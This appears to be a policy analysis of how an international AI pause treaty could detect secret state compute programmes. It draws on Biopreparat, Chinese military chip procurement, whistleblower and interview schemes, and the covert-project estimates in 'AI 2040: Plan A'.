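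## Compute inside secret programmes

Unlike a volunteer network, a secret government programme doesn't have to recruit in public. It can hide its chips even from the officials who write the state's chip declaration, who may then sign an incomplete declaration in good faith.

Suppose a ministry compiles the chip register that a pause treaty requires by asking every agency and large company how many AI chips it has. At an intelligence agency, the question goes to an administrator who is cleared for most of the agency's work but has never heard of one programme, which keeps its own short list of people allowed to know about it. The programme bought its chips through a front company, so they don't appear in the agency's accounts. The administrator reports the number in the accounts, and the ministry adds it to the total. The few people who know the number is too low say nothing, as their secrecy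 oaths require. Much the same could happen in a company if a closed team works on a classified contract and the compliance office doesn't know what the team is running.

Interviewing the people who compiled this register would reveal nothing, so inspectors who saw a 20 per cent chance of a secret programme beforehand would still see a 20 per cent chance afterwards. Interviewing more widely helps, but slowly. If 5 of 2,000 officials know about the programme and inspectors question 100 of the 2,000 at random, they have a 23 per cent chance of meeting someone who knows. If each official who knows has a 50 per cent chance of giving something away when questioned, the chance of detecting the programme is only about 12 per cent.

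### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that bans biological weapons. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that ran the largest known biological weapons programme. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Its factories made ordinary microbiological products and could switch to weapons in wartime. By 1988 the agency had at least 40 facilities in 15 cities and controlled the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. Its plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tonnes of anthrax spores in ten months.

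The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors to check compliance. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 68 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, while Western observers saw evidence of a weapons programme. But Western governments had no significant information about the programme's extent until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times as large as they had suspected.

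Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to admit outside inspectors, who toured four sites in 1991. They met denials and evasions. Staff had stripped laboratories of equipment and sterilised the production tanks. In 1992 Ken Alibek, until then the agency's second-in-command, moved to the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account. (Iraq, too, released much of what it had hidden only after Hussein Kamel left the country.)

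Leonid Brezhnev reportedly backed the Soviet programme from the start, so the leadership was not acting in good faith. But secrecy inside the Soviet system was so tight that a diplomat could have sincerely denied that the programme existed.

### Military demand for AI chips

No AI programme on that scale has come to light, but there is good evidence that armed forces want AI chips and obtain them by indirect routes. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick drew on thousands of procurement documents that the Chinese military had published over three years. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a military research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Sixteen is the largest number that the draft pause treaty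 would leave unregistered. In July 2024 a military unit sought 10 million core hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. A core hour is a billing unit that doesn't convert neatly into chip-hours.

Many purchases go through intermediaries. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) traced a network of 374 organisations, including military units, universities, shell companies and commercial middlemen, in more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records. According to WireScreen, the business-intelligence firm that published the study, the A100 appears in 177 of the records and the H100 in 58. The firm also found failed tenders and attempts to obscure what buyers were getting.

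A defence ministry's accounts might omit some of this computing power. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s for about $123,000 in October 2026, according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The recorded buyer was its management school. The university also signed five contracts this year to rent computing capacity from Chinese companies.

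The documented quantities are small. Many records concern a single server with eight chips or some rented time, and not every attempted purchase succeeded, as Thubron points out in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*. A separate review, Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, found no sign that the universities it examined were seeking large numbers of chips. Nvidia told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think that the Chinese military relied on a few dozen second-hand chips, because China has more than enough of its own. If that is right, most of the military's AI chips are Chinese-made, which are the hardest for outsiders to count.

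McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't show the total scale of military use. Public tenders cover only purchases that an army is willing to advertise, and a compartmented programme would be unlikely to publish one. All these studies looked only at China. The United States also has military and intelligence data centres, and Chinese inspectors would have just as much reason to ask about them.

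### What an exemption would do

The draft pause treaty covers national-security sites but limits foreign inspectors' physical access to them. Scher and colleagues expect some agencies would want no monitoring at all, and worry that special treatment could make the treaty look unfair. Other proposals are less specific about these sites. One August 2026 plan would put inspectors inside leading AI companies but would not cover data centres that an army runs for itself.

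A larger gap in the draft is that the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own secret programme. A visit to a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, and those two countries are at first its only members. If both agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

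A full exemption would weaken verification of more than just the exempt chips. Suppose inspectors find that 50,000 of a state's chips are missing from its declared sites. The state would normally have to produce the chips or explain what happened to them, but under a full exemption it could reply that they are in a military facility, where inspectors cannot check. Any shortfall could then have a lawful explanation, so it would no longer be evidence of cheating.

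A limited exemption would be less harmful. The state could hand over the serial numbers of its exempt chips without saying what the chips do, and the treaty could cap their number. Inspectors might also check vehicles leaving exempt sites. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants, although they could not enter the plants. But a server with eight H100s is much smaller than a missile and fits in a van, so inspectors would have to check far more vehicles.

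With such rules, inspectors might be able to certify that a state had no more than 5,000 exempt chips and that they had found no undeclared clusters elsewhere. They could not certify that the state was observing the pause, because 5,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed reach the draft treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about six days.

### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

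Governments have security reasons to resist inspection even when they are not cheating. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the visits would have provided useful evidence, but they would also have given inspectors opportunities to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

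In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Daley used this episode to introduce Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and still tolerable for the host, and often no such level exists.

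The trade-off is worst where permitted and prohibited work share a building. Vaynman and the scholar Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise from outside, while a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI between the two. A big cluster is a visible industrial site, but it may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes at once. An inspector who checks the size of a training run there could also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support secret work.

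Managed access is meant to limit what inspectors learn. In Daley's example of an agreement, a joint secretariat compares records of chip use with chip inventories and requests managed access when the evidence suggests a violation. At a military data centre, inspectors might read the serial numbers in a random sample of racks and measure the speed of the links between the racks with a device that both sides had examined. They might learn that the hall held 2,000 AI chips with links too slow for ordinary training, without seeing any of the software.

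Daley sets a stricter requirement, called filterability. Inspectors must be able to get evidence of compliance without also getting the secret. The host must be able to verify what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, rather than rely on a promise to ignore whatever else they see. Daley considers it conjecture that monitoring of large AI clusters could meet this standard against a hostile state.

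Analysts can learn a good deal from even narrow data as it accumulates. Simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine this with satellite images, job advertisements and power use. The host also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from data the rival stores today. Better analysis therefore makes cheating easier to detect, but it also makes accepting inspections more dangerous for the host.

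Filterability could work for a publicly known military data centre, but it offers much less for a programme whose existence is secret, because the host would have to admit that the programme exists before anyone could inspect it. States have sometimes shared sensitive locations confidentially, as when the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under a classified agreement included in the 1991 START treaty. But each side's satellites could already see many of the other's missile silos, so the exchange revealed less than disclosing an unknown data centre would.

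### Whistleblowers

Inspectors who don't know where to look need someone to tell them. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year, since they need no new technology. The draft treaty would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and their families from retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, and have member states offer asylum. Scher and colleagues say states could also pay for information, though governments might see that as bribing their citizens to defect. American financial regulators already pay whistleblowers who report corporate wrongdoing 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and have paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

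Whether this would expose a secret programme depends on how likely each member of staff is to report it. Biopreparat suggests that the rate can be extremely low. About 35,000 people worked there for fifteen and a half years, or some 540,000 person-years, before one defector gave the West a clear picture of it. The table applies this rate and three invented ones to a secret AI project with 300 staff.

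| Chance that a given person reports in a year | Chance of exposure within two years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 540,000 (roughly Biopreparat's rate) | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% |

The Biopreparat figure is crude. It rests on a single event, many employees probably knew little about the weapons work, and Soviet citizens could rarely leave the country. A treaty with safe reporting channels should do better, but nobody knows by how much, and the results in the table depend heavily on the difference.

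Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to raise the rate. Staff could confidentially read parts of what their employer has declared, so that a technician who maintains 3,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed 2,000. They could also regularly meet inspectors in person, which would make it harder for an employer to stop them from reporting. Neither measure reaches staff who work only on a programme that appears on no list.

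An order from a country's leaders might reach people inside secret programmes. In 1973 James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, told all employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites this as a precedent for leaders who want to make clear that joining a covert AI project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. Such an order would be particularly useful in a government acting in good faith, because it would permit people in a secret programme to tell the officials compiling the register about it, though a government that is cheating could issue the same order without meaning it.

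### Interviews and missing researchers

Interviews can reveal a violation that nobody meant to disclose. Scher and Thiergart propose holding them on neutral ground and guaranteeing the interviewees' safety. Scher (2026) suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, although a frightened witness might then say less. Inspectors would learn more from people who had to handle the chips, such as electricians, buyers and repair technicians, than from the officials who signed the declaration.

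Lie detectors are not much help. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues think a reliable detector would make interviews more robust, but they advise against developing one because governments could abuse it.

Inspectors can also look for experts who have disappeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. The draft treaty would let inspectors monitor where such people work. If forty specialists in large-scale training left their jobs in one year and none had an identifiable new employer, inspectors would have a strong lead. There is also a precedent for offering experts other work. From 1994 an international centre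 paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, which gave them less reason to sell their skills and kept them in touch with colleagues abroad.

A secret project may need fewer people than a commercial one. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, of whom only 85 were core, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, of whom 712 were core. A state could select a small team and keep it under surveillance. Cutting the staff from 300 to 30 lowers the table's 45 per cent chance of exposure to 6 per cent.

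National intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspected state's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But Scher and colleagues concede that these agencies may be unable to see what happens inside a rival's military facilities.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, a much more intrusive use of people. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and could walk through the data centres and question staff. AI systems would search this material and report possible violations to the inspectors.

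The proposal's central claim is that a slowdown needs no new technology. Companies already log their experiments, and most record their employees' screens and keystrokes. An inspector with access to these records could probably tell what a training run was for, which power meters and link limits cannot show. The claim is persuasive where governments want their companies to cooperate. The proposal avoids the technical problem of protecting secrets by accepting that most of them will be disclosed.

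The paper argues that this matters less than it seems to, because AI companies leak anyway. Employees take what they know to new jobs, and foreign states can bribe staff or hack into networks. That may be true of commercial laboratories today, but it is less convincing for a state programme that selects its staff for discretion, as Biopreparat's fifteen years of secrecy suggest.

Military and intelligence work inside the companies also makes verification harder. If a cluster serves both commercial customers and an intelligence agency, American officials would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read the agency's logs. They would probably close off that part of the company, and the inspectors could not then check all of a building they were supposed to see in full.

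Inspectors can watch only the laboratories they know about, and the paper acknowledges that ruling out hidden projects is the "remaining priority". It proposes auditing the main chip makers and suppliers and comparing total production with the chips at visible projects, with satellite images and electricity data as an additional precaution. According to the paper, this should let both countries be confident about how many chips exist.

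That is a reasonable expectation for new chips, but enough of those already sold could be unaccounted for to supply a secret programme. Inspectors inside the companies could still find useful leads, such as a delivery that never reached the data centre or code written for a cluster the company doesn't own.

### When AI does the research

Scher (2026) compared 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and concluded that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. Scher names secret data centres as the most difficult challenge and expects people to become less useful as a source of evidence. A secret project currently needs rare experts as well as chips, but it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves. Inspectors could then interview every leading researcher in the country and find that none had broken the rules,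 while copies of a model did the work at a closed military site.

Such research does not always take many chips. One analysis that Scher cites found that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Testing whether a method works at large scale takes far more, so a secret project with a small cluster might try to do its final training at a declared site. Scher recommends reviewing the code of training runs there for unpublished methods. A method with no known origin would suggest secret development. The review would miss a programme with enough hidden chips to do its own training.

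Baker and colleagues point out that even then, somebody would still have to lead the project and build and maintain the data centre. They also suggest that developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A secret programme would then need someone to remove that behaviour before using such a system, and that person could also become a whistleblower.

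## A modelled covert state project: the estimates in "AI 2040: Plan A"

How much a secret programme could achieve depends on how many chips it has and how long it can keep using them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate both. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance, so that AI far beyond human ability arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

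Plan A is less strict than the draft pause treaty. Companies keep training models in declared data centres, under a limit on ability that both governments raise together, and the number of declared chips keeps growing. In the mid-2030s the governments hold AI at about the level of the best human experts while researchers work on making stronger systems safe. Because Plan A assumes that neither government trusts the other, it has a supplement on what a secret state project could do without being caught.

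### How much a state could hide

The supplement considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the effort competently and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. On those assumptions, the authors estimate with 80 per cent confidence that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the total. These figures imply a world stock of about 300 million when the deal starts, nine times the stock of mid-2026.

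The word "unambiguous" means that American analysts might strongly suspect a project of this size and still be unable to prove that it existed. The median also does not account for the chance that investigators find the project later. The hidden share could be larger if the United States carried out the policies badly or China began diverting chips several years ahead. The authors think a secret American project could probably hide a similar share, but they studied that case less closely.

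Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, gives a single figure near the pessimistic end, with 1.5 per cent of existing chips staying hidden. By this account the two governments could trace the other 98.5 per cent, mostly because those chips sit in enormous data centres or appear in sellers' records.

Smuggling estimates offer a rough comparison with the Plan A range. Epoch AI's count of publicly alleged diversions came to about 1.5 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and its central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents came to more than 3 per cent. Both shares are above the top of the range. The figures are still compatible, because many smuggled chips might be listed on a Chinese register, and 660,000 old chips would be only 0.2 per cent of a stock of 300 million. But the comparison suggests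 that reaching the low end of the range would require much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far.

The authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they say they remain very uncertain and that further work could improve the analysis a good deal. Nobody can test the estimate against a real case, so it is best read as the considered judgement of people who have spent a long time on the problem.

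### A small share of a very large number

Half a per cent sounds like a rounding error. But 1.5 million H100-equivalents, running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, would deliver

1.5 million × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

That is about 4,700 times the draft pause treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and about 70 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. The hidden stock would reach the cap in 28 minutes.

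| Hidden stock | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of the draft treaty's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range (0.1%) | 300,000 | 9.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 930 |
| The scenario's worked example | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,600 |
| Median (0.5%) | 1.5 million | 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4,700 |
| High end of the range (1.4%) | 4.2 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 13,000 |

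These figures may be too low. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100-equivalents could do about 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 100 days, roughly three times as much per chip as the table assumes. At that rate, the median stock would deliver 1.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

A verifier who has accounted for 99.5 per cent of the world's chips can tell very little from that figure alone about whether a state could break a cap on training. The percentage shows how the hidden project compares with everyone else. To work out what the project could build, the verifier has to multiply the missing share by the size of the world's stock.

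The hidden chips could also run finished models. At two FLOP per parameter per token, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could generate about 600 million tokens a second from a model with 500 billion parameters. If each copy generated 100 tokens a second, six million copies could run at once, and they could replace many of the specialists a secret project would otherwise need.

### Why the authors expect a hidden project to be slow

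The scenario includes a side story about a Chinese project beneath a hydroelectric power station. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explained the reasoning in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The team worked out how much power the project would need, how smuggled chips would get there and how fast its AI would improve. The project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in the side story, a third of the median estimate.

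The choice of site makes sense. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 500,000 actual H100s would draw 700 megawatts. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, chips three years more advanced would do the same work on about 170 megawatts. A large dam can supply either amount without drawing on the grid, and the river can carry away the heat.

One reader of the scenario was baffled that the hidden project seems to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when the deal takes effect about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on compute. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half are used for AI research. A project with 500,000 has about 0.5% of that research capacity.

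How much this slows the project depends on how strongly research speed responds to compute. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power b, a project with half the chips goes half as fast when b is 1 and about 70 per cent as fast when b is 0.5. The table shows how long a hidden project would take to do what the whole field could have done in one year. This is a simplification to show how sensitive the answer is to b, not the AI Futures Project's own model.

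| Response to compute (b) | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.3) | 5 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Moderate (0.5) | 14 years | 8 years |
| Strong (0.7) | 41 years | 19 years |

The moderate row happens to match the reader's date of 2044 for the smaller project. With the median stock, the same assumption makes the date six years earlier, before the deal ends. Alexander reports a calculation that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. That result requires research to depend fairly strongly on compute.

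Kokotajlo concludes that the leftover compute would be too small to pose much of a threat within a couple of years but large enough to do a great deal over decades. Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect the leading companies, with far more chips, to do it in a few months. On that view, racing would be even more dangerous than a deal in which someone cheats.

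The argument is a good answer to someone who rejects a deal because of covert projects, but it is less reassuring to a verifier. If research turns out to need little compute, a hidden project under a deal is more dangerous, and so are the leading companies if there is no deal.

### Better methods and a longer pause

Unlike hidden uranium, a hidden stock of chips can become more useful with time, if training methods improve faster than the chips fail.

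Let s be the hidden share of the world's compute when the deal starts, and g the yearly gain from better methods. If a tenth of the chips fail each year and the project cannot replace them, then after t years the hidden stock can do

s × (0.9 × g)<sup>t</sup>

times as much as all the world's AI chips could have done at the start. The table shows how many years pass before this reaches 1.

| Hidden share at the start | Methods improve threefold a year | 1.5-fold a year | 1.2-fold a year |
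|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 years | 23 years | 90 years |
| 0.5% | 5 years | 18 years | 69 years |
| 1.4% | 4 years | 14 years | 55 years |

Finding most of the hidden chips delays the date surprisingly little if methods keep improving quickly. Cutting the hidden share from 1.4 per cent to 0.1 per cent delays it by less than three years if methods improve threefold a year. Slowing that improvement to 1.5-fold a year delays it by more than a decade in the median case.

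Wear matters just as much when methods improve slowly. One participant in the debate over the scenario believed that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If 30 per cent failed each year, the median stock would still catch up in seven years if methods improved threefold a year, but would take more than a century if they improved 1.5-fold. A project that had stored spare chips or could make its own would avoid most of this delay.

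The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, applies to a field in which thousands of researchers have enormous clusters for their experiments. A hidden project would have to find new methods itself or get them from outside. Plan A makes it easy to get them from outside, because it requires companies to publish nearly everything about how they train models. One of the scenario's authors estimates that under this rule a covert project could use about 38 per cent of the progress made at declared sites, compared with 7 per cent if governments kept the research as secret as they could.

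"AI 2040: Plan A" accepts the leak for two reasons. Outside experts and rival companies could spot dangerous work that a few official auditors might miss, and a company has less reason to look for better methods if its competitors can copy them at once. The plan also aims for most progress at declared sites to come from adding chips, which inspectors can guard and a hidden project cannot download.

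Critics in the AI Futures Project's comment thread think this underrates the danger. One fears that researchers will find and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would restrict the spread of new research instead. Another commenter asked how that would help, since American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories would both learn the method, and their governments could then use it in secret. The first critic replied that restrictions would at least delay its discovery.

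A third participant doubts that small groups will make such a breakthrough, arguing that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. That may be right, but it is much more reassuring about 1,000 chips in a warehouse than about a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is more compute than China had obtained legally by the end of 2025.

### Would a shutdown be more exposed than a slowdown?

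Under Plan A, the declared stock of computing power outgrows the hidden one. If the declared stock starts at 300 million H100-equivalents and doubles every year, a hidden project with 1.5 million starts with 1/200 as much. After five years it has 1/6,400 as much, even if none of its chips have failed. The declared companies can probably build stronger AI than the hidden project can, provided their governments allow it.

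"AI 2040: Plan A" also covers a full shutdown, called Plan S, in which the declared chips are off or gone and only the hidden project makes progress. The AI Futures Project thinks 100,000 hidden chips would bring little geopolitical advantage under Plan A but might bring more under Plan S. In its example, set in 2040, talks on restarting AI development have dragged on for years, while a secret project has made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from fully automating AI research. The AI Futures Project added that the outcome was not obvious from its models.

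The critic who replied would go further than switching chips off and have governments destroy many of them, along with the factories and the lithography machines that print the circuits. The critic expects rebuilding to take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive an agreement that broke down.

The critic thinks a government willing to wreck its own chip industry must be truly afraid of AI and is therefore unlikely to start a secret project. If one did, the critic puts the chance that spies would discover it at more than 70 per cent, and expects that other powers would then bomb it. Old chips would also wear out, with no factory to make replacements.

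Another participant disputed the point about fear, arguing that each government could still gain by having slightly stronger AI than the other, however dangerous both thought it was. More frightened governments would agree on a lower limit, the participant said, but each would still be tempted to exceed it. The critic answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

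The critic's most interesting argument is that Plan A would make it easier for a hidden project to use its results. To conquer anything, the owner of a secret AI system would have to build robots, factories, more chips or fleets of drones, and all of these would stand out in a world that had given up advanced computing. In the Plan A world, they would already exist in huge numbers. A state with a secretly built, superior AI might seize a few per cent of the declared clusters and connect the AI to them and to a robot economy that was already running.

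This reply applies only to uses of AI that need heavy industry. The critic concedes that an AI able to create decisive weapons in a basement would be a disaster under either plan. Satellites would also reveal little about AI used to steal secrets, launch cyberattacks or give generals better advice. By the time new factories appeared, the other side might have lost the advantage it needed to respond.

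Much of the disagreement comes from treating two dangers as one. The first is that the cheat gains power over its rivals. This depends on how far ahead it is, so growing declared compute clearly helps. The second is that the cheat builds something it cannot control. This depends on the cheat's own chips and methods, so large declared data centres elsewhere do little to prevent it, and they might make it more likely if research published there improves those methods. A shutdown that also stopped open research would slow a hidden project, but it would leave the rest of the world further behind if the project succeeded.

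Growing declared compute also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because everyone could then race with far more chips than before. In Kokotajlo's example, countries that were a year from superintelligence in 2029 might be a month away by 2033. Plan A would therefore put new American data centres somewhere like Mongolia and new Chinese ones somewhere like Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. One author puts the chance that a deal breaks down or seriously decays within ten years at about 50 per cent, and the risk that a covert project overtakes it at about 20 per cent. Both numbers are personal judgements, but if they are roughly right, catching cheats may not be the hardest part of maintaining a long agreement.

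### What finding nothing is worth

Suppose that intelligence analysts see a 10 per cent chance that the other side has a hidden project, and that a search would find it 80 per cent of the time if it existed. The search finds nothing. By the formula given earlier, the remaining probability is

0.1 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 2.2 per cent.

If 100 out of 1,000 states in the same position cheat and the search exposes 80 of them, 920 states have a clean result, of which 20 are cheating. If the search detects only half of all projects, 50 of the 950 states with clean results are cheating, or about 5 per cent.

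Both results depend on inputs that nobody can measure well, so they are less reassuring than they look. The starting estimate of 10 per cent is a judgement about another government's intentions. A suspicious defence ministry might start from 40 per cent, and a clean result from the better search would then still leave a 12 per cent chance of a covert project. The detection rate is no more certain, and it depends on the size of the project. Inspectors who would find 1.5 million chips 80 per cent of the time might find 100,000 far less often.

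The calculation also assumes a single search. A second, independent search with the same 80 per cent rate would cut the remaining suspicion from 2.2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent, but one with the same blind spots as the first would not reduce it.

Finally, the example assumes that a search finds either proof or nothing. Real searches mostly find oddities, such as a missing shipment or a power station that sells less electricity than it should. Suppose that such an oddity turns up in 60 per cent of countries with a hidden project and 20 per cent of countries without one. Finding it would raise the estimated probability of a hidden project from 10 per cent to 25 per cent. That cannot be ignored, but it is far too low to justify an attack. The Plan A estimate allows for this kind of evidence, since it defines the hidden share as what China could keep without giving *unambiguous* evidence.

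The AI Futures Project expects such doubts to shrink as verification improves. In its scenario, both governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and can audit AI without exposing secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks investigators would probably find a hidden stock of 500,000 even without these tools, but it is less sure of that. If a pause began in the next few years, the tools would not be available for some time.

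### How much doubt a state may accept

Calculation cannot determine whether 2 per cent is low enough. In 1963 the United States demanded seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that these numbers came from political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not from seismologists. More inspections would have caught more secret nuclear tests, but no instrument could show how many inspections were enough.

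One way to set a standard is to ask what would deter a cheat. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (the essay's title) applies an idea from cryptography, in which an attacker wants above all to avoid being caught. Such an attacker holds back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

If the penalty for being caught is twice the potential gain, a detection rate just above 50 per cent is enough to deter cheating. But if cheating could bring lasting dominance over every other country, the gain may exceed any penalty a rival can impose, and then even certain detection would not deter it. The penalty also has to be believable. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the United States might tolerate cheating, because it would expect to lose its own data centres if it destroyed China's new ones. Kokotajlo replied that enforcement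 should do serious harm to the enforcing country too, so that governments would resort to it only to stop something worse.

Another standard is timely warning, which means detecting a project early enough to respond. Suppose that investigators have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden project. If the project needs ten years to become dangerous, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding it in time. If it needs two years, the chance is 36 per cent. A verifier therefore cannot set an acceptable detection rate without a view on the pace of AI research, which affects how quickly the project can turn chips into a dangerous system. Confirming the finding, negotiating and acting also take up some of the available time.

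Daley suggests that advance warning of a rival's large training runs might be worth having even without a limit on AI. Each side would declare its runs beforehand and let the other monitor them, and both could keep developing AI. This agreement is weaker than a pause, but it would reduce the chance of a damaging surprise. It appeals most to governments that doubt a short lead would last, since a government that expected to win permanently would have little reason to warn its rival.

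All these standards assume that officials act on what inspectors find, and some critics of Plan A think this assumption is the plan's weakest point. A gap in the chip count could be a clerical error or a secret cluster, and the person who decides which it is may have strong reasons to prefer the clerical error. A president, for example, may not want to lose a treaty or a trade deal that depends on it. In the Sverdlovsk case, anyone who wanted to avoid a confrontation could choose to believe the Soviet story about tainted meat.

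Kokotajlo shares a version of this worry and, when asked about activity whose danger is hard to judge, called poor decisions by regulators the team's "number one concern". Plan A's remedy is transparency, since rival companies and foreign governments would see the same logs from declared data centres and could object. That would not help much with a hidden site, because most of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies and stay secret.

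To apply this to the earlier calculation, suppose investigators find 80 per cent of hidden projects, but officials explain away four in ten of those findings. Only 48 per cent of projects then lead to a public accusation. Someone outside the government who thought a hidden project 10 per cent likely should therefore still think it about 5 per cent likely if officials make no accusation. Better satellites would not recover much of the difference. Under Daley's model agreement, the parties settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and what follows from it, which would make findings harder to dismiss. If, for example, any unexplained gap above 50,000 chips triggered inspections within a week, an official could still dispute the count, but would have to do so before the deadline and in front of the other side.
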